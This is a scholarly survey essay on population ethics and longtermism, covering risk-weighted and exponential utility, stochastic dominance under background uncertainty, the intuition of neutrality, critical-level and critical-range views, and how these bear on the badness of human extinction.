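A critic who gave up Anonymity earlier can also do so here. Others may prefer to give up Prospect Separability, as the average view and many egalitarian views require. But neither average well-being nor equality is a reason to favour Great Present here. With one present person and 1,001 future people, the expected average is higher in the gamble (1.001/1,002) than in Great Present (1/1,002). Everyone is equally well off if the gamble fails, and if it succeeds, one person in 1,002 differs in well-being from the rest, as in Great Present.

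To resist the conclusion, the critic needs an objection to the risk itself. The best-known theory that provides one is risk-weighted expected utility, which Lara Buchak defends. On this theory, a gamble's value is the value of its worst possible outcome plus each successive improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², unlikely good outcomes count for much less. A 1 in 10 chance of 20 units is then worth only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so the sure unit is better.

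But risk-weighted theories satisfy Stochastic Dominance. When the background has an *s* of 100, the gamble dominates the sure unit, so Buchak's theory ranks it higher. A cautious person who follows this theory must therefore work out how uncertain she is about distant galaxies before she can decide whether to take the sure unit. Wilkinson would regard this as another case of the Egyptology problem. It seems less absurd than the original, though, because a cautious person may reasonably want to know how much her choice adds to the total risk. An investor who already holds a volatile portfolio has less reason to avoid one more small, unrelated bet.

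Russell showed that Prospect Separability conflicts with Stochastic Dominance and transitivity if it isn't restricted to independent backgrounds. Goodsell's case of Ann and Bob illustrates the conflict. Each of them has the same chances in both versions, but the total is always 2 higher in the second. Suppose we start with the first version and replace Ann's prize with the one she has in the second. Her chances are the same, so by Stochastic Dominance the new prize is as good as the old one, and by unrestricted separability this remains true when we include Bob. Doing the same for Bob gives us the second version, so by transitivity the two versions are equally good. But the second version's total is always higher, so by Stochastic Dominance it is better.

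Wilkinson's restriction blocks both exchanges, because Ann's and Bob's prizes aren't independent. But the idea behind the Egyptology objection was that unaffected things don't matter, with no condition about independence. If Stochastic Dominance and transitivity are true, that idea has exceptions, and a critic may wonder whether there are others. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds a related argument from separability unpersuasive.

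That argument concerns fanaticism, which is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* includes, among the main arguments for fanaticism, a derivation of it from Stochastic Dominance and a simple form of separability. Wilkinson's premises have the same consequence, since the proof doesn't depend on the number 1,000. If the chance of success is one in a trillion trillion, we only need a larger future and a wider background. So people who can't accept recklessness have a reason to doubt the premises, even if they don't object to taking a 1 in 1,000 chance.

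### The uncertainty we really face

Tarsney independently discovered that background uncertainty can make one gamble dominate another, and he uses this result without assuming Prospect Separability. He proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other available option dominates it. On this view, what we have to choose depends on how uncertain we really are about the rest of the universe. He admits that this dependence sounds implausible at first, but defends it.

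Tarsney's theory closely matches expected value in ordinary cases. Suppose a risky option has a 50% chance of killing one person, a probability *p* of saving two, and otherwise has no effect. Its expected value is positive if *p* is above 0.25. Tarsney assumes that background value follows a Laplace distribution and has a 95% probability of being within 500 lives of zero. The option then dominates doing nothing if *p* is above about 0.2523. But if the option could save 2,000 people instead of two, its expected value is positive if *p* is above 0.00025, while it dominates only if *p* is above about 0.003, which is twelve times as high.

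The theory does not require us to pursue extremely unlikely successes. If the alternative is to save one life for certain, a long shot can dominate only if its probability of success is higher than roughly one divided by the scale of the background uncertainty. Tarsney thinks this scale should be at least a billion lives, and probably much more. We could then be required to take a one in a million chance of a vast future, but we would be free to save the one life if the chance were 10^−30.

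In-Principle Longtermism involves a chance of up to 1 in 1,000, but the sure benefit on the other side goes to everyone alive. With a Laplace background, the scale *s* must be at least about 1,000 times the total sure benefit, however large the future is. If 8 billion people each gain one unit, *s* must be at least about 8 trillion units. With a scale of one billion, a critic who accepts Tarsney's theory could therefore still favour the present. If each person gains only a nicer lunch, worth perhaps a ten-thousandth of a unit, an *s* of 800 million is enough.

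Tarsney has good grounds for thinking the true scale is very large. The observable universe contains between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies, the whole universe is many times larger, and nobody knows an upper limit. Under one prior that cosmologists have proposed, the probability density for a universe of volume *V* falls off only as *V*^(−5/3), much more slowly than an exponential. Tarsney also points out that if we are unsure which distribution is right, the one with the fattest tails dominates the mixture far from the centre, so even slight credence in a fat-tailed distribution gives our overall uncertainty fat tails. All this assumes a finite universe, and he says little about the possibility of an infinite one.

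### A cautious theory that respects separability

A critic can also turn to exponential utility, which is averse to risk but doesn't violate separability in ordinary cases. If the total value of an outcome is *x*, let its utility be 1 − e^(−*kx*), where a higher *k* means more caution. Utility rises with value but never reaches 1. With *k* = 0.1, a sure unit has a utility of 0.095 and the 1 in 10 chance of 20 units has an expected utility of 0.086, so the sure unit is better. A 1 in 1,000 chance of any prize, however large, has an expected utility below 0.001, so the sure unit is always better than that gamble.

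An independent background doesn't change these rankings. Since e^(−*k*(*x* + *a*)) equals e^(−*kx*) × e^(−*ka*), the background multiplies the gap between 1 and each option's expected utility by the same factor. For a Laplace background, this factor is 1/(1 − *k*²*s*²). With *k* = 0.1 and *s* = 5, it is 4/3 for both options, so the sure unit remains better.

As *s* approaches 10, the factor grows without limit. When *s* is 10 or more, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory no longer ranks them. The gamble begins to dominate only when *s* reaches about 11.7. So wherever exponential utility ranks the options in this example, the ranking is consistent with Stochastic Dominance. This is because the bracket in the lower-tail formula is positive exactly when someone with exponential utility and *k* = 1/*s* would take the gamble.

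Someone can therefore accept Anonymity, Solipsist's Pareto, Stochastic Dominance, and Prospect Separability for backgrounds with thin tails, and still refuse the 1 in 1,000 chance. Wilkinson's proof, like the general theorem, needs separability for fat-tailed backgrounds as well. Pomatto and colleagues show that if the gamble with the higher expected value has a lower best prize than its rival, even a very wide normal distribution can't make it dominate. They add that the kind of fat tails they require is common in standard distributions and in economic data.

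Exponential utility helps the critic less than it seems to. Like other ceilings on value, it leaves In-Principle Longtermism true, because the sure gain can be small enough for the gamble to be better. It also has no lower limit: with *k* = 0.1, losing 100 units has a utility of about −22,000, so a 1 in 20,000 risk of that loss outweighs any possible gain. People who used this function would care more than most longtermists about preventing terrible futures. And if Tarsney is right about our actual uncertainty, all our options have an expected utility of minus infinity. To compare them, these people would have to leave the background out of their calculations, and could then choose a dominated option.

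### Risk aversion and extinction

Richard Pettigrew has used risk-weighted theory to argue that caution might favour extinction. Survival is a gamble, since the future could be wonderful or terrible. In an illustrative example with the same structure as Pettigrew's model, survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 100 units and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40 units. But with *r*(*p*) = *p*², its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so extinction is better. Pettigrew addresses the argument to total utilitarians and finds its conclusion disturbing. He thinks it casts doubt on the practice of setting priorities by combining a population axiology with a decision theory.

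To explain why a utilitarian should be so cautious, Pettigrew builds on Buchak's argument about choosing for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would be moderately good for either. If we don't know how she feels about risk, Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. We don't know how future people feel about risk either, so when we choose for them we should be about as cautious as anyone could reasonably be.

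Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk doesn't support Pettigrew's conclusion. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*². We can give them 5 units each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The coin toss is worth only 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, so both prefer the sure 5 units. Pettigrew's method applies caution to the total, which is 11 however the coin lands and only 10 if each gets 5. His method therefore favours the coin toss, even though it is meant to respect their caution and both of them prefer the sure 5 units.

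We could instead calculate the risk-weighted value of each option for each person and add up the results. This respects each person's wishes, but a total utilitarian can't accept it, because it rejects an option that is certain to produce a higher total. It also fails when a choice affects who exists, since people who might never exist have no well-defined expected welfare. Mogensen considers evaluating each person's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists. In his example, adding a person with a life worth living to one of three possible states then lowers the value of the prospect from about 6.7 to 4.6.

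His objection concerns only the appeal to respect. Someone could be cautious about the total value of the world for other reasons, and Pettigrew's argument would still apply to them. But background uncertainty weakens that argument. In the example with a 70% chance of a good future, survival dominates extinction if the background has an *s* above about 118, only slightly more than the 100 units at stake. Anyone who accepts Stochastic Dominance must then prefer survival, however cautious they are. For the same to hold for the real future, the uncertainty about the background's value would have to be about as large as the value of humanity's future. That is plausible if the universe may contain vast numbers of other civilizations, but much less so if we are probably alone.

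In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao gives a different argument against caution, which treats each choice as part of a larger series. Good and bad luck tend to balance out over a long series, and he argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to maximize expected value every time. This argument works well for a charity that makes thousands of small grants, but it is less convincing for extinction, where a single bad result ends the series.

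### Dominance for society and for each person

In *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) reach a stronger conclusion than Wilkinson without assuming fat-tailed backgrounds or separability. They use two dominance principles. Under social dominance, one prospect is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Individual dominance applies to people who are certain to exist.

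In its simplest version, the principle for individuals implies that a prospect is better if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and leaves the rest no worse off. Egalitarians reject this implication. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 1 each or 0 each, and another gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each person has the same chances in both, but only the second is certain to produce inequality.

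Gustafsson and colleagues therefore weaken the principle. We may rearrange which welfare levels come with which states only if we do so in the same way for everyone who is certain to exist. People who might not exist must be unaffected, which means they exist in the same states either way, at one fixed level. The weaker principle doesn't involve comparing existing with never existing, and it doesn't settle the choice between the two coin tosses.

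They also assume that:

- we can rank any two outcomes, even if the populations differ in size;
- Anonymity holds for outcomes;
- small changes in well-being never cause a sudden jump in the ranking when the population is fixed;
- some level *c* exists such that, if everyone is at *c*, adding another person at *c* makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

From these assumptions, they prove that one prospect is better than another if and only if it has a higher expected total, where each person contributes a value that rises with their well-being and is zero at *c*. They first show that the value of a riskless outcome must be such a sum. They can then move all the value into a single state, as in this example with two equally likely states:

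| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, state 1 | *x* | *y* | *c* | *c* |
| Before, state 2 | – | – | *w* | *z* |
| After, state 1 | *x* | *y* | *w* | *z* |
| After, state 2 | – | – | *c* | *c* |

Persons 3 and 4 exist in both states, and exchanging their levels between the states leaves each with the same chances, so the prospects before and after the exchange are equally good. The exchange puts everything of value in state 1, where we can add it up. A unit of value therefore counts the same in either state, as maximizing an expected sum requires.

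In-Principle Longtermism follows immediately. If there are more than 1,000 future people for each present person, a 1 in 1,000 chance of great lives for all the future people has a higher expected total than certain great lives for the present people. This holds even if the amount a single life can contribute is limited, because the number of lives is not.

The theorem also rules out exponential utility. Suppose Ann exists only if a coin lands heads, and Bob exists either way. Someone who applies exponential utility to the total cares whether Bob's good luck comes with heads or tails, because good luck that coincides with Ann's good life makes the world as a whole riskier. The principle for individuals implies that it doesn't matter, because Ann is unaffected and Bob's chances are the same. Prospect Separability doesn't imply this, because Ann's existence and Bob's luck both depend on the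 coin and so aren't independent. The principle for individuals is therefore stronger than it looks, since anyone who is cautious about the total value of the world has a reason to reject it.

Critics who believe in incomparability will object to the assumption that we can rank any two outcomes, which is much stronger than Same-Number Comparability. Tarsney and colleagues offer a new argument against incomparability. Suppose a life as an artist and a life as a banker are incomparable, and a slightly better artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. In one lottery, a coin toss makes one of two people an artist and the other a banker. In a second lottery, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and both become bankers on tails. The second lottery seems better, since it improves each person's prospects. Yet none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. Believers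 in incomparability must either deny that the second lottery is better or accept that a lottery can be better without having any better outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues think the second reply is more natural, so the argument makes incomparability harder to accept but doesn't refute it.

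## Whether adding good lives makes an outcome better

Teruji Thomas's additivity theorem leaves open whether a good life has a positive value. This makes no difference when two futures contain the same number of people, because raising the value of every life by the same amount raises both totals equally. It matters when one future is empty. Extinction is an enormous loss if a typical future life has a value of 1, but an improvement, apart from the harm to people already alive, if that value is −1.

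### The intuition of neutrality

Many people would accept neither answer, because they have the intuition of neutrality. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed it up in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), the philosopher John Broome shares the intuition but thinks we have to give it up.

People who have the intuition care about how well people's lives go, but they don't see this as a reason to want more people. They can agree that a new child brings joy to her parents or strains scarce resources, because they are neutral only about the goodness of the child's own life. Steele notes that some defenders explain the intuition by treating our reasons to benefit people as conditional on those people existing. Similarly, we should keep the promises we make, but that doesn't give us a reason to make more.

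Broome argues that a worry about overcrowding does not explain the intuition. People who are already alive also use resources, yet we spend heavily on keeping them alive.

The intuition also greatly affects how we judge policies, mostly without our noticing. If a safer road saves a young woman's life, she may have children, and her descendants may eventually outnumber the people the road saved. Broome knew of no economist who had counted these descendants when estimating the value of road safety. Taxes and schools also affect how many children people have, and he sees no mechanism that would later return the population to its old path. If neutrality is false, the population effects we ignore may be much larger than the effects we count.

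Hardly anyone is neutral about adding every kind of life. Adding a person whose life is full of suffering seems bad. Philosophers call this judgement, together with neutrality about adding happy lives, the procreation asymmetry. Some people also think that adding an extremely good life makes an outcome better. The intuition of neutrality therefore covers only a range of well-being levels. In the examples below, a life at level 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and the neutral range runs from 0 to 4 unless stated otherwise.

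### Why neutral can't mean equally good

Suppose we can add Nadia at level 1, add her at level 3, or not add her, and nobody else is affected. If each addition is exactly as good as not adding her, then by transitivity the two additions are equally good. But the same people exist in both, and Nadia is better off at level 3, so Same-Person Pareto implies that adding her at level 3 is better. Someone who rejected Same-Person Pareto here would be indifferent to whether Nadia's life goes well, which contradicts the first half of Narveson's slogan.

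So at most one well-being level can be neutral in the sense that adding a person at that level leaves the world equally good. Defenders of neutrality usually respond that a world with Nadia, at either level, is incomparable with a world without her. This is compatible with adding her at level 3 being better than adding her at level 1.

Rabinowicz (2009) defends this response in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*. He holds that the two worlds are incomparable because different preferences between them are permissible, so we may reasonably prefer the world with Nadia or the world without her.

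### Critical levels and critical ranges

To make these ideas precise, we can subtract a constant *q* from each person's well-being *w* before adding up:

*V*(*q*) = (*w*₁ − *q*) + (*w*₂ − *q*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *q*)

On a critical-level view, *q* is fixed, and one outcome is better than another if its *V* is higher. Adding a life above *q* makes an outcome better, and adding one below *q* makes it worse. The total view is the case where *q* is zero. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed a positive critical level in 1984. A positive level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because lives that are barely worth living lower *V*.

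On a critical-range view, we calculate *V* for every *q* in some range. One outcome is at least as good as another if its *V* is at least as high for every *q*, and if neither outcome passes this test, they are incomparable. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, compares one person at level 5 with three people at level 2:

| | One person at 5 | Three people at 2 | Verdict |
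|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 (total view) | 5 | 6 | Three people better |
| *q* = 4 | 1 | −6 | One person better |
| Every *q* from 0 to 4 | 5 down to 1 | 6 down to −6 | Incomparable |

If both outcomes contain *n* people, we subtract *nq* from both totals, which doesn't change how they compare. All these views therefore agree with the total view that Great Future is better than Great Present when the two populations are equally large, and disagree with it only when the population sizes differ.

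Some definitions of the range require a better outcome to have a higher *V* for every *q*, not just one that is at least as high. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025) shows that the two definitions are not equivalent, although people have often assumed they are. They differ at the ends of the range. If the range includes its upper end, 4, then adding a person at exactly 4 makes the outcome better under Thornley's definition, but under the stricter one the new outcome is incomparable to the original.

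### Greedy neutrality

Broome thinks that treating additions as incomparable still doesn't capture what we mean by neutral. His example is a version of Parfit's mere addition paradox, here with illustrative numbers:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | – |
| B | 8 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 3 |

B differs from A only by adding a woman whose wellbeing is in the neutral range, so B isn't worse than A. As in Parfit's version, C is better than B, so C isn't worse than A. But the man is worse off in C than in A (perhaps he dies at sixty instead of eighty), and the only other difference is the addition of the woman, which was supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral change together ought to be bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can "swallow up" harms. It can also swallow up benefits, since going from C to A helps the man and removes a person whose existence was neutral,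 yet it isn't an improvement.

Enough additions can cancel any amount of harm. Thornley starts with one person at level 20, then repeatedly lowers that person's level by 1 and adds someone at level 2. Each repetition raises *V* by 1 if *q* is 0 and lowers it by 3 if *q* is 4, so the result stays incomparable with the original even when the first person's life has become terrible.

Broome applies the point to climate change, which he expected to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year for centuries. It will also change the number of people who ever live, because it will force millions to move and because the people it kills would have had descendants. If the change in population is large and greedily neutral, then the deaths and the population change together will probably be neutral, and we couldn't call global warming bad. Broome finds this absurd and concludes that there is no neutral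 range.

Broome admits that giving up the intuition is almost as uncomfortable as keeping it. If extra people make the world better or worse, we can't be sure that global warming is bad until we know how it will affect population, and perhaps not even then, since nobody has a settled theory of what extra people are worth. Discounting future well-being would make these effects smaller, but a rate high enough to help would also make the killings in Caesar's Gallic Wars count as far worse than those in the Second World War. Broome suggests that the intuition may survive as a claim about responsibility. Just as a couple may have no duty to have a child, we may be entitled to ignore the size of future populations.

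Rabinowicz replies that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. Incomparable options often remain incomparable after one of them gets slightly worse, as in Nebel's case of the philosopher with asthma, and we should expect the same when adding people. This reply works well against Broome's example of the man and the woman, but is much less convincing against Thornley's, in which the harm has no limit.

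### Thornley's objections

A positive critical level has a different drawback. If *q* is 4, a life at level 3 is good for the person who lives it but lowers the value of the world by 1. A hundred such lives contribute −100, while ten miserable lives at level −5 contribute −90, so on this view adding the ten miserable people is better than adding the hundred happy ones. Arrhenius called this the Sadistic Conclusion, and it affects every view with a critical level above zero.

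A range from 0 to 4 avoids it, because the hundred happy lives and the ten miserable ones are then incomparable. But greediness becomes harder to accept. An outcome with ten people at level 100 is better than one with ten people at level −100, but it stops being better if we add 667 people at level 1. With *q* at 4, its value falls to −1,041, against −1,040 for the outcome with ten miserable people. Thornley points out that the added lives needn't contain anything bad. Even if they consisted of dreamless sleep and a little happiness, enough of them would stop a world of wonderful lives from being better than a world of awful ones.

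A newer objection concerns where one life ends and another begins. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley imagines a machine that replaces some of Emile's cells with those of an entirely new person, Leah. On the lowest setting, Emile walks out unchanged, and on the highest, someone exactly like Leah walks out. Suppose well-being is 5 before the machine and 4 afterwards. On the total view, the outcome is worth 9 whatever the setting. With a critical level of 4, it is worth 5 if this is all one life, because we subtract 4 once, but only 1 if it is two lives. Emile could instead skip the machine and have a life at level 8 or level 6. If there is a sharp boundary between one life and two, replacing a few more cells at that boundary takes the outcome of using the machine from better than both alternatives to worse than both. With a critical range from 0 to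 4, the drop is milder, from better than both to incomparable with both.

Defenders of critical levels can reply that on their view the number of lives matters a great deal, so a large drop is to be expected. They can also subtract the critical level gradually, as the person who walks out becomes less like Emile. Thornley thinks the gradual version still makes too much depend on identity. Suppose a scientist can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun or a new person whose life would be slightly better. To tell which choice is better, defenders would need to know whether, or how far, the duplicate's life continues the pharaoh's. These cases are far-fetched, and someone attached to critical levels might find them easier to accept than the Sadistic Conclusion.

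Thornley's own alternative, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, places the imprecision within each life. On this view, no exact amount of happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. If the acceptable weights for happiness run from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to suffering, a life is good when it contains more than one and a half times as much happiness as suffering, and bad when it contains less than two-thirds as much. Adding a life between these limits leaves the world incomparable to what it was. Adding a life with some happiness and no suffering always improves the world, so it can't cancel anything good. Thornley admits that a version of the Repugnant Conclusion returns, since enough lives containing only one small pleasure would be better than any population of wonderful lives.

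### Critical ranges under risk

Believers in critical ranges also need to rank prospects. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, assume that outcomes can be incomparable only when their populations differ in size. They add standard axioms of rational choice and a principle that respects each possible person's chances. It follows that one prospect is at least as good as another if and only if its expected value is at least as high for every critical level in some set. (Each person's contribution may be any increasing function of their well-being, so prioritarians can accept this too.)

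They then argue that the set can contain only one level. In this example, everyone who exists has the same well-being:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Ann, Bob and Cara | Ann only |
| Second lottery | Ann and Bob | Ann and Cara |

Ann is certain to exist in both lotteries, and Bob and Cara each have a 1/2 chance of existing in both, so the lotteries seem equally good. If we make Ann slightly better off in the first, it becomes better than the second. But if everyone's welfare is well inside a critical range, populations of one, two and three are all incomparable with each other, and a slight improvement for Ann doesn't change this. The first lottery is then better even though none of its outcomes is at least as good as any outcome of the second. Lederman and colleagues rule this out with their principle of Negative Dominance. Believers in incomparability can reject this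 principle, as they can in the case of the artist and the banker.

### What these views imply about extinction

Glover's pill raises ten present people from level 8 to level 10 and prevents ninety future lives. For each view, the table shows how well off those future people would have to be for the pill to make the outcome worse.

| View | The pill is worse if future people are above |
|---|---|
| Total view | 0.22 |
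| Critical level of 4 | 4.22 |
| Critical range from 0 to 4 | 4.22 (incomparable between 0.22 and 4.22) |
| Average view, no past people | 10.22 |
| Average view, 100 past people at level 2 | 2.95 |
| Average view, a million past people at level 2 | 2.22 |

A person can reject the total view and still think extinction would be a very great loss, if future lives will be good enough. On a critical-level view with a critical level of 4, ninety people at level 10 add 540 units, and a trillion people at that level add six trillion. If those people are at level 3 instead, each makes the world worse, and extinction without any killing would be better than survival. The two views therefore disagree about moderately good lives, and this matters in practice only if we expect future lives to be of that kind. Thornley concludes that people who become more confident in the total view should put more effort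 into preventing extinction.

The average view increasingly resembles a critical-level view as the unaffected population grows. Adding *n* people at level *w* to *N* people whose average is *a* changes the average by *n*(*w* − *a*)/(*N* + *n*). If *N* is much larger than *n*, this is close to *n*(*w* − *a*)/*N*, which ranks additions the same way as a critical-level view with its level set at *a*. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show that a wide range of non-additive views similarly converge with additive ones under certain circumstances. They think this bears on how we should weigh humanity's long-term survival against the welfare of people alive now.

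On the average view, once the future population is much larger than the unaffected population, making the future longer adds almost no value. If past people are at level 2 and future people will be at level 10, survival is better because it raises the average, but it can raise it by at most 8, whether the future contains a trillion people or a trillion trillion.

Critical ranges have their strangest implications when extinction kills people who are already alive. Suppose a catastrophe kills all ten present people, lowering their lifetime well-being from 8 to 3 each, and prevents ninety future lives at level 2. If *q* is 0, survival is worth 260 and extinction 30, but if *q* is 4, survival is worth −140 and extinction −10. Because the ranking depends on *q*, the two outcomes are incomparable, so the death of everyone alive does not make the outcome worse. If the future people would be at level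 10, survival is better for every *q* in the range.

A defender of neutrality who wants to dismiss the far future can't allow this last verdict, because it makes excellent future lives count in favour of survival. To avoid it, they would have to extend the range upwards without limit. But then some *q* is always high enough to make the larger population worth less, so survival is never better than extinction, however many people die and however wonderful the future would have been. Steele uses this point against Setiya, who assumes that peace is better than extinction and wants to deny only that the loss of future generations is so large. Neutrality implies that extinction isn't much worse than the death of 99% of people, since the two are plausibly incomparable. But peace and extinction are then plausibly incomparable too, which Steele suggests may be the most disturbing thing about neutrality.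 Setiya could still say that we have a duty not to let people die, but he would have to give up claiming that their deaths make extinction the worse outcome.

### Humanity as something worth preserving

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on adding happy lives. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art, cultures and wonders of nature are. Responding properly to such things includes wanting them to last. A person could therefore be neutral about whether any particular child is born and still object to Glover's contented last generation, much as someone can want a language to survive without wanting as many speakers as possible.

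Frick thinks the reason to preserve humanity is outweighed if future lives would be bad enough. He wants humanity to flourish, not merely survive.

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) objects that Frick can't say how much this additional value weighs. He raises the same objection to Samuel Scheffler, who also values humanity itself, and to Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who think extinction would wrong past people by making their sacrifices for later generations pointless.

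Fanciullo supposes that humanity will either die out without anyone being killed or continue indefinitely. If all future lives would be barely worth living, continuing seems better. If they would all be barely *not* worth living, he expects Frick to agree that extinction is better. Making one life after another slightly worse turns the first future into the second, and at some point continuing must stop being better than extinction. For someone who only adds up well-being, this happens when the total reaches zero. If Frick puts the change where the total first becomes negative, humanity's final value makes a difference only when the total is exactly zero, so it matters much less than he intended. If he puts the change further along, Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose the point. Frick could call some of these futures incomparable with extinction, but he would then have to say where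 they stop being incomparable and become worse.

Fanciullo accepts that such a point might exist even if we can't identify it, and he doesn't claim to have shown that the additional value is unreal. The same difficulty arises whenever we weigh two different kinds of value. Nobody can say exactly how many headaches are worth enduring to save a cathedral, but that is no reason to think cathedrals are worthless. Adding up well-being avoids this difficulty only if the critical level is zero. People who find the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable will want a higher level, and where to set it is also hard to justify.

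The missing weight is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to set priorities. If we don't know how valuable humanity's survival is in itself, we can't work out how much people alive now should give up for a 1 in 1,000 chance of securing it. We also can't derive that value from the trillions of people who might live, since the value Frick describes doesn't depend on maximizing their number.

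## Whether the results reach extinction itself

How bad extinction would be depends heavily on whether adding good lives makes an outcome better, and careful thinkers still disagree about this. Most of Wilkinson's proofs avoid the question by comparing futures that contain equally many people. He recognizes that this is unrealistic, because a policy that changes many people's lives also changes when they have children and how many, and so will almost certainly change the size of the future population. Many longtermists also want to reduce the risk of extinction, and extinction would affect population size more than anything else could.

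His example is a policy that strengthens healthcare systems to prevent pandemics. It would make ordinary pandemics less frequent, reduce the risk of a pandemic that causes whole nations to collapse, and reduce the risk of one that kills everybody. The first two effects would make life better for future people, while the third would affect whether there are any.

### Allowing the better future to be larger

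Wilkinson restates each result for a great future that contains more people than the okay one. The result about total, average and equality needs no change, since it already relied on a larger great future. For the others he needs a principle about adding people, which he calls Benign Excellent Addition. On this principle, there is some well-being level, however high, such that if outcome B is better than outcome A and contains the same people, adding one person at that level to B leaves it at least as good as A.

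Suppose a new vaccine improves everyone's health and also leads one couple to have a child, who has a wonderful life. The vaccine would be an improvement even without the child. Benign Excellent Addition implies that the outcome with both the vaccine and the child is not worse than the outcome with neither. It doesn't imply that the child's existence is a further improvement.

The proof that uses Anonymity now goes through an intermediate outcome:

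| | Priya | Frank | Flora | Gus | Gita | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Present, Okay Future | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Intermediate outcome | 0 | – | – | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Okay Present, larger Great Future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By Anonymity, the intermediate outcome is as good as one in which Priya is at 1, Frank at 0.5 and Flora at 0. By Same-Person Pareto, this second outcome is better than Great Present, because Frank gains and nobody loses. We then change the intermediate outcome by raising Gita from 0.5 to 1 and adding Hana at 1. Raising Gita is an improvement by itself, so if a great life is excellent enough, Benign Excellent Addition implies that the resulting outcome is at least as good as the intermediate one. By transitivity, (0, 1, 1, 1) is better than (1, 0, 0).

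Gita starts at 0.5 because the principle applies only when the change would be an improvement even without the new person. That improvement can be tiny, so Gita's gain can be divided to allow any number of additions. To add a million people, we can raise her from 0.5 to 1 in a million small steps and add one great life at each step.

A more familiar principle, Mere Addition, would make the proof simpler. It implies that adding any life worth living, without affecting anyone else, leaves an outcome at least as good. But Wilkinson points out that Mere Addition leads to the Repugnant Conclusion when combined with a principle like Average-Total-Equality Dominance, much as in Parfit's mere addition paradox. Benign Excellent Addition doesn't justify the first step of that paradox, because the lives added in that step are far from excellent.

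The proof that uses Same-Number Comparability extends in the same way. Once the larger great future is shown to be better than Great Present, the arguments about risk need few changes. In both the step-by-step argument and the argument from Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto, the larger population exists whether its members have fantastic lives or only okay ones. In the separability argument, we replace the great future that follows success with one that is larger and even better. The new outcome is at least as good as the old one by Benign Excellent Addition, so the whole prospect is at least as good by Stochastic Dominance.

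Wilkinson concludes that critics face similar costs if they want to deny "that it can be valuable to mitigate risks of human extinction".

### When nobody comes after us

This conclusion goes further than his proofs, none of which includes an outcome involving extinction. In every restated result, the neglected future still contains more people than are alive now, and a failed attempt to improve the future still leaves people with okay lives. The results therefore show that a policy can be worth choosing when it makes the future both better and larger, but they don't compare a great future with no future.

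Wilkinson doesn't examine that comparison. The rest of this section is original analysis, except for the claims credited to particular authors.

Let No Future be the outcome in which everyone now alive has a great life and nobody is born afterwards. The alternative is Okay Present, Great Future, as before. (No Future isn't a world without people, since past and present people exist either way. Bader doubts that even an impersonal theory can compare a populated world with one in which nobody ever lives, but this doubt doesn't apply here.)

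The Anonymity proof can't be used here, because it worked by raising Frank from an okay life to a great one, and in No Future only Priya exists and her life is already great. We can still use Anonymity to rearrange the great future (0, 1, 1) so that Priya has one of the great lives and somebody else has the okay one. Priya then loses nothing compared with No Future, but we still need to know whether adding one okay life and one great life to hers improves the world. Neither remaining principle settles this, since Benign Excellent Addition applies only to excellent lives and Same-Number Comparability doesn't cover outcomes that, like these two, contain different numbers of people.

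Mere Addition would settle the question at once. Adding someone with an okay life to No Future gives (1, 0), which is at least as good as Priya's great life alone. Raising Priya's welfare to 1.1 gives (1.1, 0), which is better than (1, 0) and, by Anonymity, as good as (0, 1.1). So an okay life for Priya and a slightly better than great life for one future person would be better than No Future. The future would need only as many people as the present. But accepting Mere Addition rules out Wilkinson's way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

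Average-Total-Equality Dominance does reach extinction in some cases. It can't do so in the simplest case, where everyone who ever lives has the same well-being in No Future, because no outcome can be more equal than that. But the principle can apply if lives are unequal. In this example, zero is a neutral life:

| | Two people at 10 and 8, then nobody | Two people at 9 and 7, then forty at 12 |
|---|---|---|
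| Total | 18 | 496 |
| Average | 9 | 11.8 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.77 |

The second outcome does better on all three measures, although both present people are worse off in it. In the real world, No Future would contain a great deal of inequality because of the people who have already lived. Adding a large enough future population of equally happy people, with better lives than the historical average, would raise total and average wellbeing and reduce the variance. Anyone who thinks no such future could outweigh a loss to the present must reject the principle. Wilkinson concedes that critics may lose little by rejecting it, which weakens this argument for longtermism.

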